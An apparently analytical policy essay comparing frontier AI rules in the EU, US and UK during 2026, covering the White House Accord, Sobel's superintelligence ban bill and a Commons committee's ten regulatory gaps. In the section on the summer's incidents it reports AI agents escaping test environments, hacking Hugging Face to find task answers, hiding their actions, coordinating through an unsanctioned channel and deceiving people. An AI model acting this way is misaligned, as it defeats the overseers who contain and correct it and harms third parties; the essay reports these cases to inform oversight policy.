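On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, did not. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord is not confined to systems that far exceed human ability.

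The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It originally set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines and lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX owns. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

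The promise of an outside auditor goes further than the AI Act or either state law. None of them requires one, though California makes large developers explain how they use outside assessors. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it received the first findings a year later.

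The Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a commitment. The administration is considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until they are, state law may matter more than the Accord's terms. A company that misled the public about what its auditor had found on catastrophic risk could be breaking SB 53, whose ban on false statements applies wherever the company makes them.

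### One model sold in Brussels, Sacramento and London

Suppose a Californian company with revenue of $2 billion decides on 1 February 2027 to train its first frontier model. The training will take 3×10^26 operations, 30 times the European threshold and three times the Californian one. It starts on 1 March and runs at a steady pace for 90 days, passing 10^25 operations on the third day and 10^26 on the thirtieth. The company knew in advance that it would pass both thresholds, so it cannot wait until those days to comply. It puts the model on sale in Brussels, Sacramento and London on 1 July.

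| What the company must produce | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model will exceed 10^25 operations | European Commission | By 15 February |
| Safety framework (SB 53) | The public, on the company's website | From 1 March, with a review every year |
| Written appointment of a representative in the EU | The representative, with a copy to the AI Office on request | Before 1 July |
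| Summary of training content | The public | By 1 July |
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | By the date in the request |
| Transparency report with summaries of risk assessments (SB 53) | The public, on the company's website | By 1 July |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule |

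London does not appear in the table because the company does not have to file anything there about the model's dangerous capabilities. It must still obey British laws, such as those on personal data and consumer protection. It may invite the Institute to test the model before July, and many companies in its position would.

Suppose a customer in Antwerp uses the model to run machinery in a warehouse. On 5 August the company learns that the model has ignored an instruction to stop and that a worker has been badly hurt. The company must report this to the AI Office without undue delay, though the Act does not specify a number of days. California counts a loss of control that causes injury as a critical safety incident and does not limit this to injuries in the state, so the company must also report it to California by 20 August. If the machine were still running and other workers were in danger,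 the company would have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

The company would almost certainly have customers in New York too, since it sells online. It would then have to keep a disclosure statement on file there and report the accident by 8 August. It would have no duty to tell the British government anything, even if a warehouse in Leeds was using the same model in the same way.

Keeping quiet would be most expensive in the EU, where the maximum fine would be 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million. California could seek up to $1 million for the missing report, and New York could seek up to the same amount for a first violation. The Commission would have to weigh the gravity and duration of the breach before setting a fine. It could also restrict sales of the model across the EU, which might cost the company much more.

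### Is Britain in between?

Some American states regulate frontier AI developers, as the EU does, which makes it harder to describe Britain as halfway between a regulated Europe and an unregulated America.

| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | AI Office can require it | By agreement with CAISI; the two state laws give no right of access | By agreement with the Institute |
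| Incident reports | To the AI Office without undue delay | California: 15 days. New York, from 2027: 72 hours. Both: 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty |
| Outside audit | Not required by the Act; Commission can appoint experts | Voluntary, under the Accord | Not required |
| Power to stop a model | Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None in the state laws; the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two models in June 2026 | None |
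| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million | None |

Britain has less binding law on frontier AI than the EU or the US. A developer that ignores every request from the British government breaks no law aimed at frontier models, but the same conduct could lead to a court case in California and a large fine in the EU. Even California's modest law requires developers to give officials regular information that the AI Security Institute can only request.

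One can defend the idea that Britain is in the middle by comparing only national governments. Britain and the US federal government both rely on voluntary testing, and London, unlike Washington, is not trying to remove existing laws. But this comparison leaves out the rules that the largest American developers have to follow and Washington's influence over companies based in the US. If Congress or the courts overturned the state laws, Britain would look closer to the middle even if it did nothing.

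The better defence is that law is only one measure. The Institute has three years' experience of testing models, while the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months. A government whose skilled staff can examine a model early may learn more than one that receives a well-drafted document. Britain has a good claim to be ahead of the EU in the quality of its testing, but a weaker claim to be ahead of the United States, whose agencies saw the newest models first this autumn.

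People in Britain also benefit from other countries' laws. The Californian frameworks and transparency reports are published online, where the Institute can read them. Its access to confidential incident reports is less certain. SB 53 allows California to share these reports with the federal government and its own state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which might be broad enough to include the Institute, but New York would decide whether to do so.

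## January to October 2026: a lapsed safety law, a call for a ban and the October measures

During 2026 Keir Starmer's government worked on a law that might have required developers to submit their models for testing before release. *The Guardian* reported this on 18 September. By then Starmer had left office and the plan had lapsed without reaching Parliament as a bill.

### A testing law that never reached Parliament

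Compulsory testing had been the core of the short bill that stalled in early 2025. Kyle then merged that bill into a wider one on safety and copyright, which was dropped before the end of the year. In early December 2025 Liz Kendall all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence Online's *December AI policy update* (2025). Ministers hoped to deal with harms from AI through the Online Safety Act, and with child sexual abuse material by amending a bill on crime and policing. A law on testing alone remained possible, and it would have covered only a few developers and avoided the copyright dispute.

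Ministers said little in public to suggest that such a law was coming. On 26 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd replied that people were still debating what the term meant and whether superintelligence was achievable, and pointed to the work of the Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Three days later Lord Hunt led a debate in which peers discussed an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament records that Lloyd began her reply with the benefits of advanced AI for science, public services and growth.

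Some in Parliament pressed for a different kind of law. In the Lords debate of 4 June, Lord Holmes called for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). His bill would have applied to AI throughout the economy, whereas a testing law would have concerned a handful of companies. According to UK Parliament, when peers raised AI legislation again on 16 July, the minister offered them the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would relax rules, and the Institute, which has no powers.

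The simplest explanation for the lapse is that the testing law ran out of time. The King's Speech of 13 May did not include it. Ministers can introduce a bill that the speech leaves out, but one of them has to want it enough to fight for parliamentary time, and Starmer's government ended that summer. Fear of an American reaction may also have slowed the work, as it probably had in early 2025. Officials had been developing the idea on and off for two years, but the new government did not take it up.

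### A minister for AI and a taskforce

After Andy Burnham became Prime Minister, he abolished DSIT and divided its work. Science and innovation went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The culture department's name again includes "digital", a word it lost when Sunak created DSIT in 2023. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, now issues the main statements on AI security.

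Narayan became Minister of State for AI. He attends cabinet but does not run a department. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he presented his cabinet seat as evidence that Britain took the technology seriously. According to Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Burnham had said that others had to persuade him to have a cabinet minister for AI.

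Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce that reports directly to him, as Hogarth's taskforce had reported to Sunak. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the new taskforce. The 2023 white paper had cited his review's warning against rushed regulation. The new taskforce has a broader remit than Hogarth's, covering economic growth and public services as well as resilience to AI risks.

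These changes gave AI stronger representation at the top of government but gave no one new authority over developers. They may also have made policy harder to settle, because responsibility for AI is now spread across several departments. On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

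### The summer's incidents

Burnham's ministers had to deal almost immediately with a series of accidents involving AI agents. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). One model can run as many agents at once, and in this case there were more than a thousand (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to the assignment OpenAI had set them. They also tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

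Anthropic also reported incidents, as did the Institute, where models under test in July had deceived real people. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) explained that in each case people had given an agent a task, usually with some rules or details about its surroundings, and left it to work for hours or days. The agent chose its own methods, some of which went well beyond what anyone had intended. In one case, agents used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment. In another, hundreds of agents set up a channel to coordinate over several days.

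Narayan asked MPs to keep the incidents in proportion. All of them happened while companies or the Institute were testing or developing models, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. In some cases staff had configured the environment wrongly or set a task that nobody could complete as instructed. Some models had been told that they were in a simulation, and continued to act as if they were after they reached the real internet. Existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

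That is reassuring about the technology but much less so about the people running it. The companies and the Institute are among the world's most expert organisations at handling these models, yet they had not followed practices that Narayan considered sufficient. His statement also said that the organisations affected had all met the cybersecurity standards that applied to them. If so, compliance with the normal standards did not keep the agents out in these cases, and the most promising place to prevent a repeat is inside the laboratory, before an agent escapes. Good defences elsewhere are still worth having.

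### The September warnings

People inside the AI companies then made it much harder for ministers to treat the subject as a technical matter. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), but judged that current models posed a low risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown the same month, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

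A figure such as 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check as they could the result of a cyber test. But these people had access to unreleased models, and a company that asks for a slowdown is asking for limits on its own business. The timing added to the effect, because *Fortune* reported late in September that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

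Narayan's answer was for countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, 28 September 2026). This is sensible advice for cyber-attacks, where a well-protected network can stop an intruder, but it is a less complete answer to Coxon and Hubinger, who worried about systems that people could not control at all.

### Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted Britain to ban superintelligent AI. In a July article for PoliticsHome, he argued that nobody would control such a system if it were built with anything like today's methods. It would improve and copy itself, and resist attempts to shut it down. He said racing to build it first would bring no advantage, because a country could not own it as it owns a weapon, and it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other.

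Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill has four main parts:

- It bans the "development, deployment and operation" of artificial superintelligence systems.
- It provides for monitoring and restricting precursors, meaning developments that could lead to such a system.
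- It creates criminal offences, with possible penalties that include large fines and imprisonment.
- It places a duty on the government to seek an international agreement, with the aim of a global ban.

The bill has very little chance of becoming law. Sobel used the ten-minute rule, which allows an MP who is not a minister to make a short speech in favour of a new law. The Commons scheduled the next stage, the second reading, for Friday 13 November. Such bills usually wait behind other private members' bills on the Fridays reserved for them, and if time runs out before a debate, a single MP can block progress by objecting. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue.

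Sobel did well on that measure. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham to support the bill and to ask him to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative peer who asked ministers about superintelligence the same day. The signatories were only about one in 20 members of the two Houses, but they came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP.

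A guest commentary for RUSI, the defence think tank, similarly argued that the Institute's voluntary tests could not protect the country if anyone, in Britain or elsewhere, built a superintelligent system. It called for Britain to start with a ban at home. By the commentary's own reasoning, though, a British ban would not stop a foreign developer, so its value would depend on persuading the United States and China to adopt something similar.

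### Could anyone apply the definition?

The bill defines superintelligence by the danger a system poses, not by how clever it is. It covers a system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The danger must come from the system's capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" as they do their jobs, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

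This wording avoids comparing a machine's general intelligence with a person's, which nobody agrees on how to do. Current models are far better than experts at some tasks and worse than children at others. A similar American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders covers, among other things, systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. A court would struggle to apply that phrase. Lloyd's complaint in January that people still disagreed about the meaning of superintelligence is therefore weaker against Sobel's bill, because a court could apply the bill's test without settling that disagreement.

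The test is hard to apply to particular systems, however. It clearly excludes a chatbot that helps customers choose a mortgage, and it clearly covers a system that has copied itself into data centres across the country and is resisting every attempt to shut it down, but the ban would already have failed if such a system existed.

It is harder to say whether the quoted definition covers GPT-6.2 Astra. With its cyber safeguards off, the model broke into the Institute's Zero Energy network in every run. If it could also break into the computers that police use to send officers to emergencies, it could make a human authority ineffective for at least some hours, and an attack during a terrorist incident could seriously damage national security. The definition is based on what a system can do and does not require it to act on its own. Read literally, it might cover this model, which people can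 already buy.

Sobel probably does not intend this. When he introduced the bill, he described superintelligence as "an entity in its own right", able to improve and copy itself and to resist being switched off. The definition would be narrower if it required those traits. An amendment he proposed earlier to another bill came closer, covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). The word "autonomously" would exclude a hacking tool that a person directs. But the amendment also requires that the system be able to upend international stability, which is at least as hard to prove as anything in the later bill.

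Under either wording, a company might commit the offence before it could have found out by testing. The bill makes it an offence to develop the system, and a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. Criminal law can deal with this by punishing only people who knew of the danger or were reckless about it. That would be fairer, but it would also give companies a reason not to examine their models too closely.

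The rules on precursors could solve much of this if they were based on things that people can measure. The Institute already tests whether models can copy themselves to other computers or would sabotage safety research, and the AI Act already uses computing power as a threshold. A regulator could require permission for training runs above a certain size, or make a company stop and report if a model managed to copy itself in a test. Companies would then know in advance what the law required. But many precursors are also abilities that customers pay for, such as programming skill and working for days without help, so Parliament would have to decide how much useful AI it was willing to give up.

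So the definition is too uncertain to be the sole basis for a prison sentence, but it could be used to state what the law is meant to prevent, or to justify an emergency order once there was evidence about a particular system.

### Why ministers refused

The government said the bill was not the right approach. On the day Sobel introduced it, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

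Ministers gave fuller reasons when they responded to a related proposal. Sobel's earlier amendment, supported by more than ten MPs from several parties, would have let a minister order British data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. In early September peers also called for such emergency powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Ministers rejected the idea within days, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available or was developed in another country, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a BBC report.

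Narayan made the same point in his October speech. Because companies distribute increasingly capable models openly, he said, Britain cannot be "an isolated island". This is a good argument against relying on a national ban. A criminal in Manchester could still download a model published abroad, and an attacker overseas would not need British computers.

The argument that someone else will build it is weaker as a case against having any power to act at home. If a dangerous system is running in a data centre in Slough, switching off the data centre stops that copy, even if others exist elsewhere. It is also true of most things restricted by international agreements that someone else will build them. If each country waited for all the others, most would reject domestic rules, and Sobel's bill tries to deal with this by pairing its ban with a duty to negotiate. Ministers could reasonably have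 said that the drafting was too vague or the penalties premature.

The pressure continued after the bill was refused. On 26 October the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for an international agreement, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*.

### The measures of 12 October

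Ministers announced their own plans on 12 October, a day after *The Telegraph* reported that Washington had dropped its objection to the Institute testing new American models. Narayan said in his speech that he would "legislate wherever necessary". He also wanted Britain to become one of the hardest countries to attack with AI.

The most developed measure uses frontier AI to protect the government's own computers. In two pilot programmes involving 18 departments, government experts used the models to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories of source code. Narayan announced an "urgent extension" of the work, starting with the systems at highest risk.

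The figures are encouraging, although they do not measure how many of the flaws an attacker could have used or how serious the damage would have been. Speed matters because an intruder with the same models could find the same flaws, so Britain's defences depend partly on prompt access to foreign models.

For the second measure, the government said in October that it was developing plans for what officials should do when agents cause serious harm. It had already committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a team that could respond to accidents with agents. Such an accident could spread more quickly and widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

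If an agent escaped from a company's test environment and started copying itself to rented servers in several countries, officials would want the developer's records of what the agent had been doing, and would want the servers' owners to close the accounts. Officials can plan in advance who will contact whom, but a plan cannot make a foreign developer hand over its records, and Narayan did not announce a power to demand them.

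The third measure was a promise to consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through the Lords. The fourth was to explore how British hardware expertise could help with verification, meaning checks by outsiders on what a company says about its AI. A chip could, for example, keep a secure record of how much computing a training run used. An inspector could then compare the record with the company's account without seeing the model. Such checks would be very useful for enforcing an international agreement, because governments are unlikely to limit their own companies if they can't tell whether rivals are cheating. But the technology is still at the research stage, and a company would have no reason to install the chips unless a law, a treaty or a customer required it.

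| Measure | Whom it mainly affects | What it requires of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws with frontier AI | Government departments | Nothing |
| Response to incidents with agents | Government and its security bodies | Nothing |
| Changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services and their suppliers | Undecided on 12 October |
| Hardware verification | Researchers and chip designers | Nothing yet |

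Narayan did say that developers should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. Sixteen companies had already promised this at Seoul in 2024, and Narayan's statement is no more legally binding than their promise.

His speech also contained an unintended argument for a law. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833, and he rightly concluded that laws need expert institutions to enforce them. But the Factory Act of that year also gave the four original inspectors the power to enter a mill without its owner's consent. The AI Security Institute has far more staff, but it has to ask AI companies for access to their models.

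### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill that Narayan wanted to strengthen deals mainly with potential victims of cyberattacks. It requires organisations that provide essential services, such as health, energy and transport, to identify and manage threats to their computer systems. A hospital, for example, would have to prepare for an attack by an AI agent much as it prepares for an attack by a criminal gang.

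Ministers had already proposed one large addition in August. It would let them order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier on grounds of national security, or to disable or remove products already installed, according to *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026). They adapted the idea from the powers Britain had used to restrict Huawei equipment in its 5G networks. The new powers could be used more secretly, because ministers would not have to name the supplier in public or send it a copy of the order.

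This could seriously threaten an AI company, because a minister who thought a model was unsafe could have it removed from British hospitals, power stations and water companies. But the order would bind only those customers, and the developer could keep selling the model to everyone else. The order also fits awkwardly with the government's objection to a kill switch, since the model would remain available abroad. The difference is that removing a product from a hospital protects that hospital whatever happens elsewhere, but supporters of the kill switch said much the same about data centres.

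On 19 October the government proposed another amendment, this one directly about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI occur and stop them from happening again. More detailed regulations would follow after ministers consulted the industry.

The amendment may go much further than this suggests. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. If an energy company or a data centre used a developer's model, regulators could treat the developer as a critical supplier under the bill, even if it was in California.

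Smith opposes the clause, so her account probably emphasises its widest possible use. Even so, a power to require tests would be new for Britain, and it is surprising that ministers presented it as a way to learn from incidents. She also has a good point about scrutiny, because the government added the clause at the last main stage for amendments and she expected 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it.

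Her other objection is less convincing. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She attributes the British delays to regulatory friction, but Britain had no law on frontier AI at the time, so other rules or commercial decisions must account for them. The higher European figure is better evidence that regulation can slow releases, though the difference is only four percentage points and the EU differs from Britain in many other ways.

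The clause would not necessarily revive the testing law that had lapsed under Starmer. Hospitals and power companies can depend only on models they already use, so the new power suits models on the market much better than models still in a laboratory. A developer with no customers in essential services might not be covered at all, however dangerous its next model was. Ministers could perhaps close some of these gaps in later regulations, for example by requiring a company that already supplies the electricity grid to test each new model before release. Until they publish those regulations, developers cannot know which models they would have to test or when.

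## November 2026: the ten gaps identified by the Business Committee

The clause that ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would reach AI developers only through the essential services that use their models. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a much wider plan, the fullest proposal so far for a British law on frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any right to see a new model and weak protection for whistleblowers. Seven of the committee's 11 MPs are Labour, two are Conservative and two are Liberal Democrat.

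### From jobs to safety

The committee came to the subject through its inquiry into AI and the workforce. Its first witnesses, in April, were the academics Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall, and in July it questioned three ministers, including Narayan. By September it had turned to safety and invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. The possible questions it published in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included whether companies should decide for themselves if a model was powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require it.

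The hearing took place on 13 October, the day after Narayan announced the government's measures. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels that afternoon. Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, sat on the first with Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's former chief scientist. The second consisted of policy executives from the four companies, and the third of de Zoete and two senior civil servants. The next day, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said that Parliament could not allow companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

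The committee finished its report on 10 November, four weeks after that hearing, which is very fast for proposals that would affect some of the world's largest companies. The committee describes the report as the first in a series.

Byrne's committee argues for safety rules partly on economic grounds. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. This would increase output by between about £12 billion and up to £38 billion each year. The committee thinks that Britain will get the full benefit only if people trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

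The estimates do not show that a law on frontier models would speed up adoption. A law firm choosing software to draft contracts probably worries more about mistakes and client confidentiality than about agents escaping from a laboratory. A serious accident could change that, but the case for the committee's proposals rests more on the dangers of frontier models than on growth.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

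The first gap is that nobody in government has defined which harms a law should prevent or how much risk is acceptable. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer sets its own limits. The Business Committee wants the government to make these decisions with advice from researchers and to answer to Parliament for them. Ministers could set the limits in regulations, which they can update more easily than an Act.

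It is hard to turn a general fear into a limit that officials can measure. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A ban on giving novices serious help with biological weapons would need a test, perhaps comparing how far people get with and without the model, and a figure for how much improvement is too much. Setting a limit for loss of control is harder still. Engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a reactor's pumps will fail, but no such records exist for AI systems that resist correction.

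### A right to see the model

In October Narayan told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. But the Institute gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The Business Committee says voluntary cooperation has made the Institute's work possible but does not guarantee access before release.

To be useful, a statutory power of access would have to cover the versions of a model that testers need, including one with its safeguards off, and guarantee enough time to test them. Developers would also need to give notice of large training runs, because officials cannot ask for a model they don't know exists. The developer could keep the model on its own servers and let testers connect remotely, which would reduce the risk of theft.

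The government could keep the power in reserve. The Institute would keep asking for models as it does now, and an official would issue a formal demand only if a developer refused.

The hardest problem is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament can best influence them through the British market, because it can ban the sale of a model in Britain until someone has tested it. A sales ban would do little about a model the company keeps for its own research. It would also put an American developer in a difficult position if the White House again asked it to withhold a model from the Institute. In that case, Parliament could delay the British launch without fining the company for obeying its own government, but British businesses would have to wait while foreign competitors used the model.

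The Institute would also have to keep up with new releases. If the law required a full test of every minor update, the Institute would have less time for the models that mattered most.

### Checking what developers say

Testing a model shows some of what it can do, but not whether the company protects the model from thieves or supervises its own agents properly. Developers currently choose which claims about security and supervision outsiders may check. Byrne raised a recent example with Burnham on 30 November, saying that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some of the redactions may have been necessary for security, but readers cannot judge that without seeing the missing passages.

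A regulator could choose the auditors, make the developer pay for them and receive the full findings in confidence. But qualified auditors are scarce, and many have worked for the companies they would be checking. The committee hopes that AI assurance, the business of checking claims about AI systems, will become a British export. Compulsory audits would give assurance firms customers, but if developers chose their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to please them.

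### Inside the laboratory

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July. In the letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she noted that the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

No British law on frontier AI sets standards for how a developer trains a model, lets its staff use it or contains it during tests. The Business Committee wants controls on all three, including enforceable containment rules. A regulator might require developers to isolate test systems from the internet, record messages between agents and get permission before running a highly capable model without safeguards.

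Parliament has very little power over how developers contain their models. A British inspector could visit a laboratory in London but not one in San Francisco, and strict rules in London might encourage companies to move the work abroad. Britain could make developers hand over their containment records before selling a model in the country, but officials would learn about some failures months late and would learn nothing about models never sold in Britain.

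### Evidence before release

In April, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan restated the policy of regulating most AI at the point of use and said the Institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions, according to UK Parliament.

The committee considers the lack of safety evidence before release a gap. At present, the government has to find a danger and persuade the company to act. If companies had a duty to supply this evidence, they would have to explain to a regulator why a model was within the legal limits before putting it on sale. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs already do this with a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim with evidence. An AI developer might claim that its model could not help a novice make a weapon, and support this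 with trials. If the trials showed that the model could help, the developer would need evidence that its safeguards prevented this.

Current tests could not support a much broader claim, so the regulator would need to ask about particular dangers and say how much evidence was enough. If it demanded proof that a model was safe in every respect, no frontier model would pass.

### Reporting incidents

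In the letter, Onwurah also asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like OpenAI's and whether Narayan thought them adequate. British law does not require frontier developers to report such incidents. Judging by the Business Committee's questions to the companies, a reporting duty might cover deceptive behaviour, bypassed safeguards, unauthorised copying and evidence that people may be losing control.

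These categories are sensible but very broad. Developers deliberately provoke deception in tests, and if they had to report every case within a day, officials might overlook a serious one. A better rule would require an immediate report when an agent escapes a test environment or copies itself without permission, and a regular summary of less serious events. The reports could go to the Institute, which has the staff to understand them, with a copy to the NCSC if other organisations are at risk. Companies would be more open if the law penalised hiding an accident much more heavily than the accident itself.

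### The power to stop a model

When the Institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe enough, the developer decides. The Business Committee objects that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ", and lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as a gap.

A regulator could use such powers to delay a launch in Britain, restrict a model to approved customers or make the developer switch off a feature. It could also order a developer to withdraw a model that people already use, which would be much more disruptive. A hospital that relies on a model to sort referrals, for example, cannot safely lose it overnight, so the developer might have to keep an earlier version running for customers to switch back to.

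OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy with its cyber safeguards off, shows how hard it could be for a regulator to decide whether to block a model. Whether a regulator should have blocked Astra depends largely on how well the safeguards work in the version on sale. The Institute's testers could get past the safeguards of every model in their 2025 report, so a rule against selling any dangerous model with breakable safeguards would probably have kept all the most capable models off the market. But a rule that ignored this weakness would hardly ever block a model. The regulator would need intermediate measures, such as allowing general sale but limiting advanced cyber work to customers whose identity the company had checked.

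It would also matter who gave the order. A minister is accountable to Parliament but might hesitate to upset the US government or a major investor. An independent regulator would be under less political pressure, but voters could not remove it. One solution would be to let the regulator stop a model for a short period, perhaps 14 days, after which a minister would have to confirm the order. The company could appeal to a court, and the judge would need to see confidential test results.

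The ministers' objection to Sobel's kill switch also applies to an order to stop serving British customers, since a determined attacker could buy access through another country. But the order would end most ordinary use in Britain, including use by people who did not know the model was dangerous.

### Models that nobody can recall

Such an order would do very little once a developer had published a model's parameters. The Business Committee therefore wants stronger safeguards before an irreversible release. It is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control. Businesses across the British economy could come to depend on these models. At present, a developer can publish a model without telling the British government or letting anyone test it.

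Testers would have to examine an open-weight model with the changes an attacker might make, because a user can train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. A developer could leave dangerous biology out of the training data, which would be harder to reverse than training the model to refuse, though an attacker might add the material back. The developer could also offer the model as a closed service for several months, watch for misuse and publish the weights only if nothing serious had happened. A regulator could use those months to decide whether to forbid publication.

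These rules would be much easier to enforce against a company with an office or paying customers in Britain than against a Chinese laboratory that gives its model away. Parliament could ban British data centres from hosting an unapproved model and essential services from using it. This would make accidents in those services less likely, but it would not stop criminals from using the model.

Open models also have advantages. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study how it works. No foreign government can switch it off, which has mattered more since the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. If British rules discouraged American and European companies from publishing open models, British users might depend more on closed American models or on Chinese open ones.

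The case for restricting publication is strongest for the small number of models that could help someone kill many people. Even a delay of a few months could be valuable, because it would give governments and businesses time to prepare. For less dangerous models, the benefits of publication probably outweigh the risks. British law can do very little about models published in China, so controlling them would need an international agreement. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention that Britain could pursue in 2027.

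### Compensation and whistleblowers

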